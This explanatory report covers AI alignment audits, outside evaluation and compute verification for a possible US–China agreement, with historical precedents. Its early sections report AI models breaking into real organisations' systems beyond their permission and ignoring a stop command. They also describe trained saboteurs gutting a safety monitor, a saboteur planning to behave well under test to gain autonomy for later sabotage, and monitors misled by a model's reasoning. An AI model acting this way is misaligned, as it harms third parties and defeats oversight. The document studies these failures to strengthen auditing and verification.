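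The other models went wrong in different ways. One internal research model tested whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. In the original run it stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it acted against the target (67% of replays instead of 69%). A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator to zero. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command to stop didn't work. It went on to break into another organisation's system, and tried to give up seven more times during the run.

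A tester who varied only the realism of the exercise would therefore have learned little about Opus 4.7. This kind of behaviour can also occur without the configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

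Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. They had also been too imprecise to show which of two versions of Mythos 5 was better aligned. Anthropic had trained one of the versions with extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't succeed. The version without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

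Monitoring could also miss the behaviour. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Newer monitors that can halt a run caught the behaviour reliably.

How often a model does this sort of thing depends almost entirely on which runs one counts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven runs this serious, or one in 69 million. Six of the seven turned up in a search of about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which the models might have had internet access, or one in 23,500. In a new test that recreated the conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That test used an AI auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and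 it counted a wider range of harms, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, they show that a model can rarely fail on average and still be likely to fail in a particular situation.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better on the new test, at 31% and 33%. They took harmful actions only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. Researchers can't tell from this whether the models would be more careful in a real system or would convince themselves that it was simulated too.

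Another recreation gave a clearer result. It copied parts of an attack by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated during the attack through an unauthorised message board. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the recreated attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. The test could therefore at least detect the tendency in a model that had it.

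### An audit that caught three saboteurs

Researchers can also use deliberately corrupted models to test whether a whole audit works. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. They also included two models without this training. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of the saboteurs fixed the crash by emptying the lists of warning signs the monitor looked for.

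An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each model, starting from about 700 instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, without knowing how researchers had trained them. He identified all five correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97%, and the chance for each harmless model below 50%.

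The automated auditor would have caught only one saboteur by itself. It usually flagged sabotage in individual conversations, but the evidence was lost in its overall scores and summaries because even the harmless models behaved erratically. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An audit that needs an experienced person to read conversations will be hard to speed up as the number of models grows.

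The result is good evidence that the audit can catch blatant sabotage, but weak evidence about its error rate. At 95% confidence, an audit that detected all three sabotaging models could still miss up to 63% of such models, and one that correctly cleared two innocent models could still wrongly flag up to 78% of them. (The 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers.) Even if every conversation were independent, 2,100 clean conversations would limit the rate of misbehaviour only to about one in 700.

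Treutlein and colleagues also made the task easier than a real audit might be. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide from auditors or to recognise tests, and all three sometimes committed obvious sabotage. If a model made only honest-looking mistakes, no single conversation would incriminate it. The auditor would have to notice that the model's work was slightly worse than it should be, which the automated auditor did not do effectively.

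One conversation shows how a more careful saboteur could pass a test. An employee ordered the model to release another AI system without authorisation. The model refused, after writing in its reasoning that if this was a test, refusing might "build trust and give me more autonomy later for actual sabotage". The auditor knew the motive only from this written reasoning, without which the refusal would have counted in the model's favour.

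Audits of this kind are at about level 7 for blatant misbehaviour, because a version of the real procedure worked on realistic models. For models that hide their aims or recognise tests, they are at level 3 or 4. The second case matters most for a hand-off in 2027.

### Convincing people outside the company

An outside evaluator can check whether a company has chosen its tests fairly, but only with enough access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a version with fewer restrictions, along with the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal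 team had to approve the published account.

Evaluators are also short of time. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks, much of it spent restarting failed runs and checking for cheating. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and three weeks attacking OpenAI's in October, and found new weaknesses both times. METR's agreement to investigate the Claude incidents was initially for eight weeks. A company that allowed two weeks before release could get a capability estimate, but not an investigation as deep as these. METR's list of 2026 publications up to early November includes only two pre-deployment evaluations, one of GPT-5.6 Sol and one of Claude Opus 5.5.

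Readers of an outside review also need to know what the company removed from it. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted version and could comment on the redactions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under tighter limits in October. They saw only Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but asked only for minor changes and made no redactions. Outside reviews can still have an effect. After criticising the February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

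The terms improved that month. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions and question staff, so they may see problems before a model goes into internal use. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic can still require the removal of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The public may therefore learn METR's conclusions without the evidence for them, as happened with its study of research speed.

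Embedding evaluators in a company is easier than making them independent of it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Their deep access also makes them attractive targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August that intruders had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

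Embedded evaluation has reached about level 7 at one company. It may persuade customers and American regulators who already trust METR. Chinese officials have little reason to accept the word of an American non-profit working in an American company's offices, and American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese one. The two governments would need joint inspectors, or equipment that lets both sides run an agreed test without handing over the model.

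## Compute verification: how it would work, and how long it takes to build and install

Equipment that two rival governments could both rely on would also help them enforce an agreement about computing power. Suppose the United States and China agreed to run only approved models in their large data centres. Each would want to check four claims about the other:

1. Its declared chips are where it says they are.
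2. It has no large undeclared site.
3. Its declared chips are running finished models, not training new ones.
4. Those chips are running a particular approved model.

The claims get harder to check further down the list because each needs more detailed evidence than the one before. Looking for undeclared sites is a partial exception, since it depends more on investigation than on new technology.

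### From counting chips to identifying a model

Governments could locate declared chips with little new technology. As Astral Codex Ten points out, only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so sales records show where most of the chips went. The biggest data centres also use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors inside a data centre can compare its equipment with the declaration. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests measuring operations per second, memory and the connections between devices.

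Monitoring declared data centres can't rule out a secret one elsewhere. Plan A estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, but nobody has tested this estimate. IFP would give the search to intelligence agencies, which could use satellite images, infrared sensors and supply-chain records. All the other checks depend on this search, because a government with a large enough secret site would have no need to break the rules at a monitored one.

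Telling inference from training requires evidence from inside the data centre. Verifiers may soon be able to estimate roughly how much computing power goes to each, but Cankaya (2026), in the draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, argues that these totals reveal little about whether an operator is obeying rules on particular models, and calls for evidence that identifies each piece of work. A verifier could also use that evidence to look for approved models doing forbidden things, such as running a fraud. This would be harder than checking any of the four claims, because someone has to judge what the model's output was for.

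Agreements might also cover training. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a promise to train models with agreed code and data. Cankaya would verify inference first, and rely on audits of finished models until researchers know how to verify training.

### Following one request through a monitored data centre

Cankaya proposes equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres, in principle using parts already on sale. The design was published to attract corrections, and nobody has built the whole system. An operator runs the data centre and a verifier checks it. In a US–China deal, each government would act as verifier in the other's data centres. The design assumes that the operator wants to cheat and has its government's help, and that the verifier wants to steal the operator's secrets.

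Engineers first draw a boundary around a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred if they are used for inference, and make sure data can cross it only through certain cables. Guards, cameras and sensors track who enters the building and which devices they touch.

Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract. The request arrives as light in an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to a network tap. The tap records the request without interrupting traffic, and it records the model's reply in the same way.

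The tap then computes a hash of each batch of traffic, which is a short string of characters calculated from the data. Changing any part of the data would change the hash completely, and it is practically impossible to work back from the hash to the data or to find other data with the same hash. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. If the operator later altered its records, they would no longer match the hashes the verifier already held, so the hashes serve as what cryptographers call a commitment.

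The operator needs to know that a foreign tap isn't leaking the contract. A second splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out, and the operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that they contain nothing extra. The tap might still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its signal. To remove any such message, the operator converts the light into electricity and back, and varies the timing, before passing the signal on. Another splitter returns a copy of this signal to the verifier's tap, so the verifier can confirm that the operator didn't change the hashes.

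Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends the list to an isolated room inside the data centre, over a link that can physically carry signals in only one direction. The operator must supply the matching traffic and state which model produced the reply. The room contains at least three small groups of computers, each with different hardware and software. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust a different group.

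Each group checks that the traffic matches its hash. It then runs the customer's request again on the declared model, compares the new reply with the recorded one, and checks that the model is on the approved list. An answer leaves the room only if all the groups agree, and it is as short as possible. The contract stays in the building, and if nothing is wrong, the verifier might learn only that those hashes passed.

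An operator that can't produce the matching traffic fails the check. A reply that doesn't match is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied about the model or a component may have malfunctioned. If the groups of computers produce different results, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. The design doesn't yet specify how that investigation would work.

### Why the design needs three sets of computers

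A single trusted computer would be much simpler, but neither government could be sure that the other's chips were free of sabotage. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuitry. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya therefore advises researchers to give up on complex chips that both sides trust. With three independent sets of computers, an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way at the same time. Both sides would have to trust only simple parts that they can take apart, such as glass splitters and one-way links.

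*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same principle to the tap itself. Processors, each trusted by a different party, compute the same hashes and check one another. The design still needs engineering tests and attempts to defeat it.

Rerunning a request is a useful check only if an honest operator would get the same reply twice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and occasionally a word in the reply. Cankaya's solution is to record everything that affects the order, including the type of chip, the model's weights, the software, how the chips divide the work, and how many requests they process together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has used this method to reproduce results exactly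 for Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

One critic of the draft objected that every component would have to stay repeatable through every software update, and that the burden would drive honest users to unmonitored chips. After Cankaya replied that much inference software already gives repeatable results, the critic conceded the point for inference but not for training. Each training step depends on the state left by the earlier ones, so a verifier can't easily pick one at random and rerun it.

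Network taps are a mature technology. The German stock exchange used 60 specialised devices to record and timestamp its traffic, and about 100 American service providers have similar equipment for legal wiretaps. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the cables leaving a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of what the data centre costs. Taps on the much busier links between its chips would cost about 0.2–1.5%, and would probably have to record a random sample of the traffic.

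Training is harder to monitor partly because it relies on those busy internal links. The boundary would have to enclose every chip in the training run, or the taps would have to handle far more data. A run spread over several data centres would be even harder to monitor, because the verifier would also have to secure the cables between them.

### How many samples are enough

The verifier can afford to run work again only because it needs so few samples. If it checks each piece of work with probability *p*, and *k* pieces break the rules, the chance of catching at least one is:

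P(caught) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 3,000, this gives 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A verifier that checked one piece of work in a thousand would therefore probably catch an operator that broke the rules 3,000 times.

By the 3/*n* rule for rare failures, if 0.1% of the work breaks the rules, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This is true whether the data centre handles ten million requests a day or ten billion, so the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the data centre.

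The amount of cheating that could go unnoticed does grow, however. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day. If about 11,000 random checks found nothing wrong, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. That could still be almost 4.8 million requests a day, about what 56 of the chips can handle. If the chips were H100s, 56 would be more than three times the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored sites.

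The figure would fall to about six chips with ten times as many checks, or with ten days of the same audit if the cheating continued at a steady rate. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a long-running secret project than a short one.

These figures assume that running the work again always exposes a violation. If it did only half the time, the chance of catching an operator that broke the rules 3,000 times would fall from 95% to 78%. The operator must also be unable to predict which samples the verifier will choose, and all traffic must pass through the taps. Data might leak out as radio signals or through the power supply, for example. Cankaya thinks shielding and deliberate noise could hold such leaks to a few kilobits per second, but manufacturers still assemble the best power-line filters mostly by hand.

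False alarms may be harder to deal with than missed violations. If the system examined five million pieces of work a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, the verifier would have 50 false alarms to investigate every day. If it treated each one as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it got used to dismissing them, it could dismiss real cheating too.

How often this happens would depend on the rule. Checking whether a reply came from an approved model gives a definite answer. To detect forbidden uses, Cankaya proposes AI "inspector agents" that would read the records inside the isolated room, but several readers of the draft expect these agents to raise many false alarms. An agreement that began with a list of approved models would avoid most of this trouble.

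The case for random checks also rests on deterrence, which requires the expected loss from getting caught to exceed the expected gain from cheating. This may deter governments that expect to deal with each other for decades. As another reader pointed out, it may not deter a misaligned AI, which might need to succeed only once. The AI's traffic could also pass every check, because matching hashes and replies show which model ran but don't reveal whether its aims were good.

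### Other ways to limit or detect forbidden work

Governments could combine taps and recomputation with several other mechanisms. Some would limit what an operator could do if it bypassed the taps, and others would provide separate evidence.

**Bandwidth limits** make it hard for chips to train a large model together. In a large training run, racks of chips repeatedly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas a model in use mostly receives and sends text. At one byte per weight, an update to a model with a trillion weights would be a terabyte. Sending it at 10 megabytes per second would take about 28 hours, while a page of text would take less than a thousandth of a second. Scher (2025), a survey for MIRI, examines such limits in depth, among other mechanisms.

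Setting a bandwidth limit costs little, since it mostly means removing or slowing down network equipment. But it would hinder services that handle a lot of video, and it would have less effect on training methods that send smaller or less frequent updates. Researchers have not measured how much less at the scale of the largest data centres, so bandwidth limits are at about level 3 on the nine-step readiness scale, even though the equipment is ordinary.

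**Memory wiping** shows that a machine isn't keeping anything from one period to the next, such as a partly trained model. The verifier has the machine fill its entire memory with numbers that look random, then asks for the contents of a few randomly chosen locations. If the machine answers correctly and fast enough, it must have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

Sending all those numbers to a rack of machines would take two to three hours, so Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* has each machine calculate them from a short starting value. A machine rigged to cheat might then save space by recalculating a number only when the verifier asked for it. Amodo makes the calculation too long for this to work. In the test on ordinary memory, the machine could do about 41,000 steps in the millisecond allowed for an answer, but recalculating a number took at least 65,536 steps.

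Amodo Design estimated, from tests on a server with Nvidia's H200 chips, that wiping one tray of a newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk could take more than 24 hours. The 24-hour estimate is based on a single one-terabyte drive, which started at its advertised speed but slowed to an average of 160 megabytes per second. Wiping several disks at the same time might be much faster.

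The machine can't do anything else during a wipe, so a daily 43-minute wipe would use about 3% of its time, while a daily 24-hour wipe would leave no time for work. One solution would be to keep the disks outside the monitored racks. Amodo expects less than one gibibyte of memory to be impossible to wipe, but it has not yet dealt with the memory in network switches. Memory wiping is at level 3 or 4.

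**Zero-knowledge proofs** could eventually replace the isolated room. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the secret data that went into it. An operator could prove that a reply came from an approved model without showing anyone the weights or the customer's request.

Such proofs take a lot of computation. In tests that Cankaya cites, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, so 100 chips, or 0.05% of the 200,000, could produce the 11,000 checks in the earlier example. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would raise the share to 0.5%, which is still practical.

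That estimate assumes that a trend measured on smaller models continues. Current proof systems work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet made one that reproduces the exact rounding of AI chips on a large model. Many current systems also reveal the model's basic structure, which companies might want to keep secret. The technique is at level 3 or 4.

**Power sensors** provide rougher evidence. Training and inference tend to use electricity in different patterns, and a meter can record the pattern without reading any data. Hausenloy and Li, whose work Cankaya cites, gave a Claude-based AI inspector readings of power, temperature, memory use and processor activity, which it used to tell training from inference and to estimate the model's size. Meters can't identify a particular model, and they would be much less reliable if an operator disguised its power use. They are cheap and could support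 other evidence, but are at about level 3 as a check on an operator that might cheat.

**On-chip mechanisms** have the chip report what it is running. Some exist, including Nvidia's Confidential Computing, and could be at level 8 or 9 for a customer who trusts Nvidia. They are at about level 2 for use between rival governments, for the same reason that the isolated room needs three sets of computers. IFP suggests developing more robust versions.

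New on-chip features would also take a long time to spread. Cankaya notes that AI hardware has lead times "measured in years", and chips already in use would lack any new feature. Suppose designing and producing the new chips took two years, and the world's total AI computing power then doubled every year. Three years after the new chips went on sale, and five years after the project began, the old ones would still provide about an eighth of the total, assuming nobody retired them. Equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres avoids this delay.

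### What existed in late 2026

The most complete attempt to build such a system is a pilot by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm. The firm says the pilot combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. It uses a statistical test called DiFR, which can show whether a reply came from the declared model even if small rounding differences prevent an exact match.

The pilot tests the central idea on real AI hardware, but much of the work remains. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for the same approach, reports that Amodo graded the status of 17 engineering tasks that Plan A's verification system requires. Only four were active, and most of the others had not started or were not on track. Six of the tasks are entirely physical, such as installing taps and securing buildings, so AI that writes software quickly will speed them up less than the others.

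Testing against attackers has also begun. The startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers decides how to test the verification mechanisms and publishes the results even when a mechanism fails. This should provide some of the scarcest evidence, because developers have less incentive to publish failures of their own designs.

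Anthropic has gone furthest toward using such a tool in its ordinary operations. In an October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company announced a prototype that runs on production inference and checks that replies come from a specific set of model weights. While developing it, Anthropic began adding digital signatures to all text that passes to and from models inside the company, so it can detect any alteration. The signatures have exposed one fault so far, which was extremely rare and harmless.

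The prototype was finished about six and a half months after the project started, even though Anthropic postponed the deadline from May to September to put people on other security work. This shows that a leading company can build one of these tools quickly when it owns the chips, has the engineers and doesn't have to convince a rival. The prototype is at about level 7 for checking Anthropic's own systems, but the company has not shown that it could convince a foreign government, which would have to wonder whether Anthropic had tampered with the checker.

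Anthropic also built a trial version of a highly secure research environment, but it gives less reason for optimism. The project focused on how much the restrictions would slow staff and did not add matching physical security. Cankaya's design relies on physical measures (guards, sealed equipment and secure cabling), and nobody has yet shown how quickly a company could install them throughout a large data centre.

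### How long the rest could take

Published estimates of how long compute verification would take to build and install range from about a year to never, partly because they refer to different things. Harack (2025) concludes in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could verify AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Harack is much less hopeful about verifying AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which governments would be reluctant to open to inspection.

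| What would be ready | Lead time | Source | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measure of how much computing power a developer has, and where | Now or soon | UN Scientific Advisory Board | Declared chips only |
| Plan A's technology for monitoring data centres | 1–2 years | Astral Codex Ten | Getting the technology ready to install |
| Verification of AI in data centres | A few years, with serious effort | Harack | Building special-purpose hardware and installing it |
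| Hardware that two rival states would trust | Two years, or never | Optimists and pessimists cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board | Production at scale, for the optimists |
| Taps on copper cables inside data centres | At least 1 year | Cankaya | Only the work before manufacturing starts |
| New features built into AI chips | Several years | Cankaya's draft | New chips, not those already in use |

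IFP's assessment sounds much gloomier. IFP says that technical AI verification is "still in its infancy", that very few people work on it, and that most of the promising technologies have no working prototype yet. Besides the fully verifiable data centre, IFP calls for shared hardware for teams to test their designs and a competition in which they try to cheat one another's systems.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Harack's estimate depends on a serious effort, whereas IFP describes the current one. The work could take only two years once a government decided to fund it properly, even if few people are working on it now and most of the tasks have not started. The optimists also tend to point to components that already exist, such as optical splitters and fast hashing hardware, while IFP asks whether anyone has made them work together.

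Some disagreement remains even after allowing for this. Plan A's estimate of one to two years comes from people who want the plan to succeed. Scott Alexander, who reports it in Astral Codex Ten, contributed to the plan and has recommended grants for organisations developing the technology, so he knows the field well but is not neutral. Amodo's disk tests show that apparently simple steps can take much longer on real machines. On the other hand, Anthropic's prototype suggests that IFP's description may already be a little out of date for checks that a company runs on itself.

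A prototype is also only the first of three stages, and the second is testing under attack. Lucid's testbed can start on individual mechanisms, but testing the complete system has to wait until it is built. One round of testing is unlikely to be enough. METR's attacks on the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI both exposed new weaknesses, and a verification system would have to withstand a rival state, which those systems did not.

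The last stage is installation in existing data centres. Cankaya thinks this should take weeks or months, but that is a design requirement, not a measurement. Manufacturers would have to produce the taps in large numbers, and both governments would have to approve the people installing them. Several practical questions are still open, including how to power the taps and the isolated room without creating a way for data to leak. Starting installation before the attack tests were complete would save time, but engineers might have to replace equipment in every data centre if a test exposed a serious flaw.

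If Plan A's one to two years covers only the first stage, and attack tests and installation each take six months to a year, the complete system would take roughly two to four years. If a well-funded effort started in December 2026, the United States and China could be using the system between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. A company that only wanted to check its own inference could have a working tool in 2027, and locating declared chips could begin as soon as the two governments agreed to let inspectors in.

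## How earlier deadlines and verification programmes turned out

The estimate of two to four years for a complete compute-verification system comes from adding up the stages of a plan, and people who estimate this way tend to finish late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, they predicted 34 days and took 56, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. They had imagined how the work would go instead of recalling how long similar work had taken, and they tended to explain away past delays. People did not underestimate others' completion times in the same way.

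In reference-class forecasting, a planner collects similar finished projects, works out how far each overran its estimate, and assumes that the new project will overrun by an amount in the same range. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average British cost overrun then fell from 38% to 5%. The 38% comes from an earlier Treasury study, because the government no longer held the older records. The fall also reflects better estimates, and the projects may have cost just as much as before.

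The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) includes schedule data on 1,318 IT projects from around the world. About half finished on time, but a fifth took at least 58% longer than planned, and the average overrun was 28%. The median overrun among the 36 British projects was 51%, so estimates depend heavily on which projects are used for comparison. Overruns were measured from the approval of a full business case, a stage that most AI verification tools have not reached.

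Researchers disagree about why projects overrun. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, describes the science as far from settled, and some scholars blame complexity and honest error more than optimism. The past record is useful either way, provided it covers enough projects. The British guidance suggests 20 to 30 similar ones, but nobody has finished an AI verification programme of the kind a treaty would need. The nearest cases are the dated safety goals of AI companies and the long effort to verify limits on nuclear tests. They are too few to give a reliable percentage for overruns, but they show which kinds of work run late.

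### Dated safety goals at AI companies

Anthropic published the first goals of its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026 and archives those it has finished or changed under *Previous goals*. By late October it had closed seven dated goals.

| Goal | First target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic finished it on 29 March |
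| Choose and begin one to three "moonshots" (ambitious security projects) | 1 April 2026 | Two were under way by 2 April |
| Finish the first phase of a trial secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Anthropic moved the date to 30 September and broadly met it |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic declared it met on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced a reply | 30 September 2026 | Met |
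| Make alignment checks more complete and systematic | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
| Find ways round its own safety filters better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic finished it on 6 October 2026 |

The last goal is the most encouraging. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in it and called it a research problem, but finished 87 days early, in about 33 weeks instead of 45. It helped that success was easy to recognise, since an attack either gets past a filter or doesn't, and that an AI could make huge numbers of attempts without supervision.

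The secure research environment was delayed for a different reason. Anthropic gave itself about six weeks for the first phase but took about six months, because it moved people to more urgent security work. It also left out most of the physical security the goal called for. This was the only project whose date moved, as the prototype for checking replies was due on 30 September from the start.

Under the alignment goal, Anthropic kept its public constitution for Claude up to date and used interpretability in its alignment assessments. It tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It also checked a sample of its training data against the constitution, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped the routine checks.

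Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't carry them out. It explained the retirement by saying it wanted time to consider which alignment goals would be most effective. That may well be right, but the five goals still open concern security, misuse, internal monitoring and policy. None is mainly about alignment, which matters most for a hand-off to AI researchers. Anthropic also chose and graded these goals itself, so its record of mostly meeting them is weak evidence of how well it would meet a deadline set by events.

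OpenAI set a far more ambitious deadline in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company promised the work 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over those four years. A solution would have to include evidence that convinced researchers in machine learning and AI safety.

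OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of these people said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. The announcement set no yearly milestones, so the team could fall far behind without missing a formal target.

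The four years end in July 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it did not yet know how to safely reach aligned, fully self-improving AI. On present evidence, the company will miss the goal.

By its own measurements, OpenAI did meet a dated goal for capabilities. In autumn 2025 it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but the goal allowed for human direction. The next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is harder because, as Fortune describes it, the system would set its own research questions.

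The goals that companies met were mostly to write something, start something, or build something with a clear test of success, and few people outside the company had to agree. The goals that went badly required evidence that a model was safe, or staff and chips that other teams also wanted. Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 needs that kind of evidence. Building a prototype compute monitor is more like the goals that companies met, though getting a foreign government to accept it is not.

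A company can also postpone a release instead of the safety work. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a model on 30 November to develop new protections, and that Amodei might delay it further if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Six weeks is short compared with other delays in this record, such as the nearly 20 weeks by which the first phase of the secure environment slipped.

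### Verifying limits on nuclear tests

Nuclear testing is the closest precedent for verification between rival powers, and the first estimate of what it would require was optimistic. In July and August 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva for seven weeks to work out how to police a test ban. They concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships, backed by inspections, could identify most explosions down to about five kilotons. According to *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, treaty negotiations began on 31 October that year, and the United States would sign only if an effective control system existed.

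The estimate lasted a few months before new American tests showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Theorists also calculated that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity would produce a much weaker signal.

The American government responded with research, and the Department of Defense began the programme that became Project Vela on 2 September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Sandia Lab News reports that Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had formed its own detection group the month before. In May 1960 President Eisenhower announced a major expansion of the underground part of Vela. Its yearly budget rose from about $10 million to $66 million, and the aim was to become much better within two years at detecting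 and identifying underground explosions.

The research narrowed the political dispute. By 1962 the results suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes would look like explosions than previously thought, so the United States could ask for fewer inspections on Soviet territory. It reduced its demand to seven a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty of August 1963 therefore left out underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's borders. The first pair of Vela satellites went into orbit that October, about a week after the treaty took effect and four years after the programme began.

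Well over a thousand underground tests followed. Meanwhile the United States equipped a worldwide network of standardised seismographs, which DARPA's *Vela* describes as part of the same effort. DARPA, the defence research agency then called ARPA, ran Vela. The country spent $202 million on seismology for test monitoring before 1970, unadjusted for inflation.

The next treaty, signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Verifying it meant estimating an explosion's yield *Y* from its seismic magnitude *m*:

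*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The value of *a* depends on the rock. American seismologists knew the exact yields of explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less. If this adds 0.35 to the magnitude and *b* is 0.75, a formula calibrated in Nevada overestimates Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of about 440 kilotons.

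Seismologists understood this bias long before governments agreed how much to correct for it. During the 1980s, while the treaty remained unratified, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the data were consistent with compliance.

Then the politics changed. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Soviet test site, and the first was running within two months. Official talks opened in November 1987. By September 1988 each country had measured one of the other's explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, partly with a cable the United States had already developed. Engineers buried the cable near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed it.

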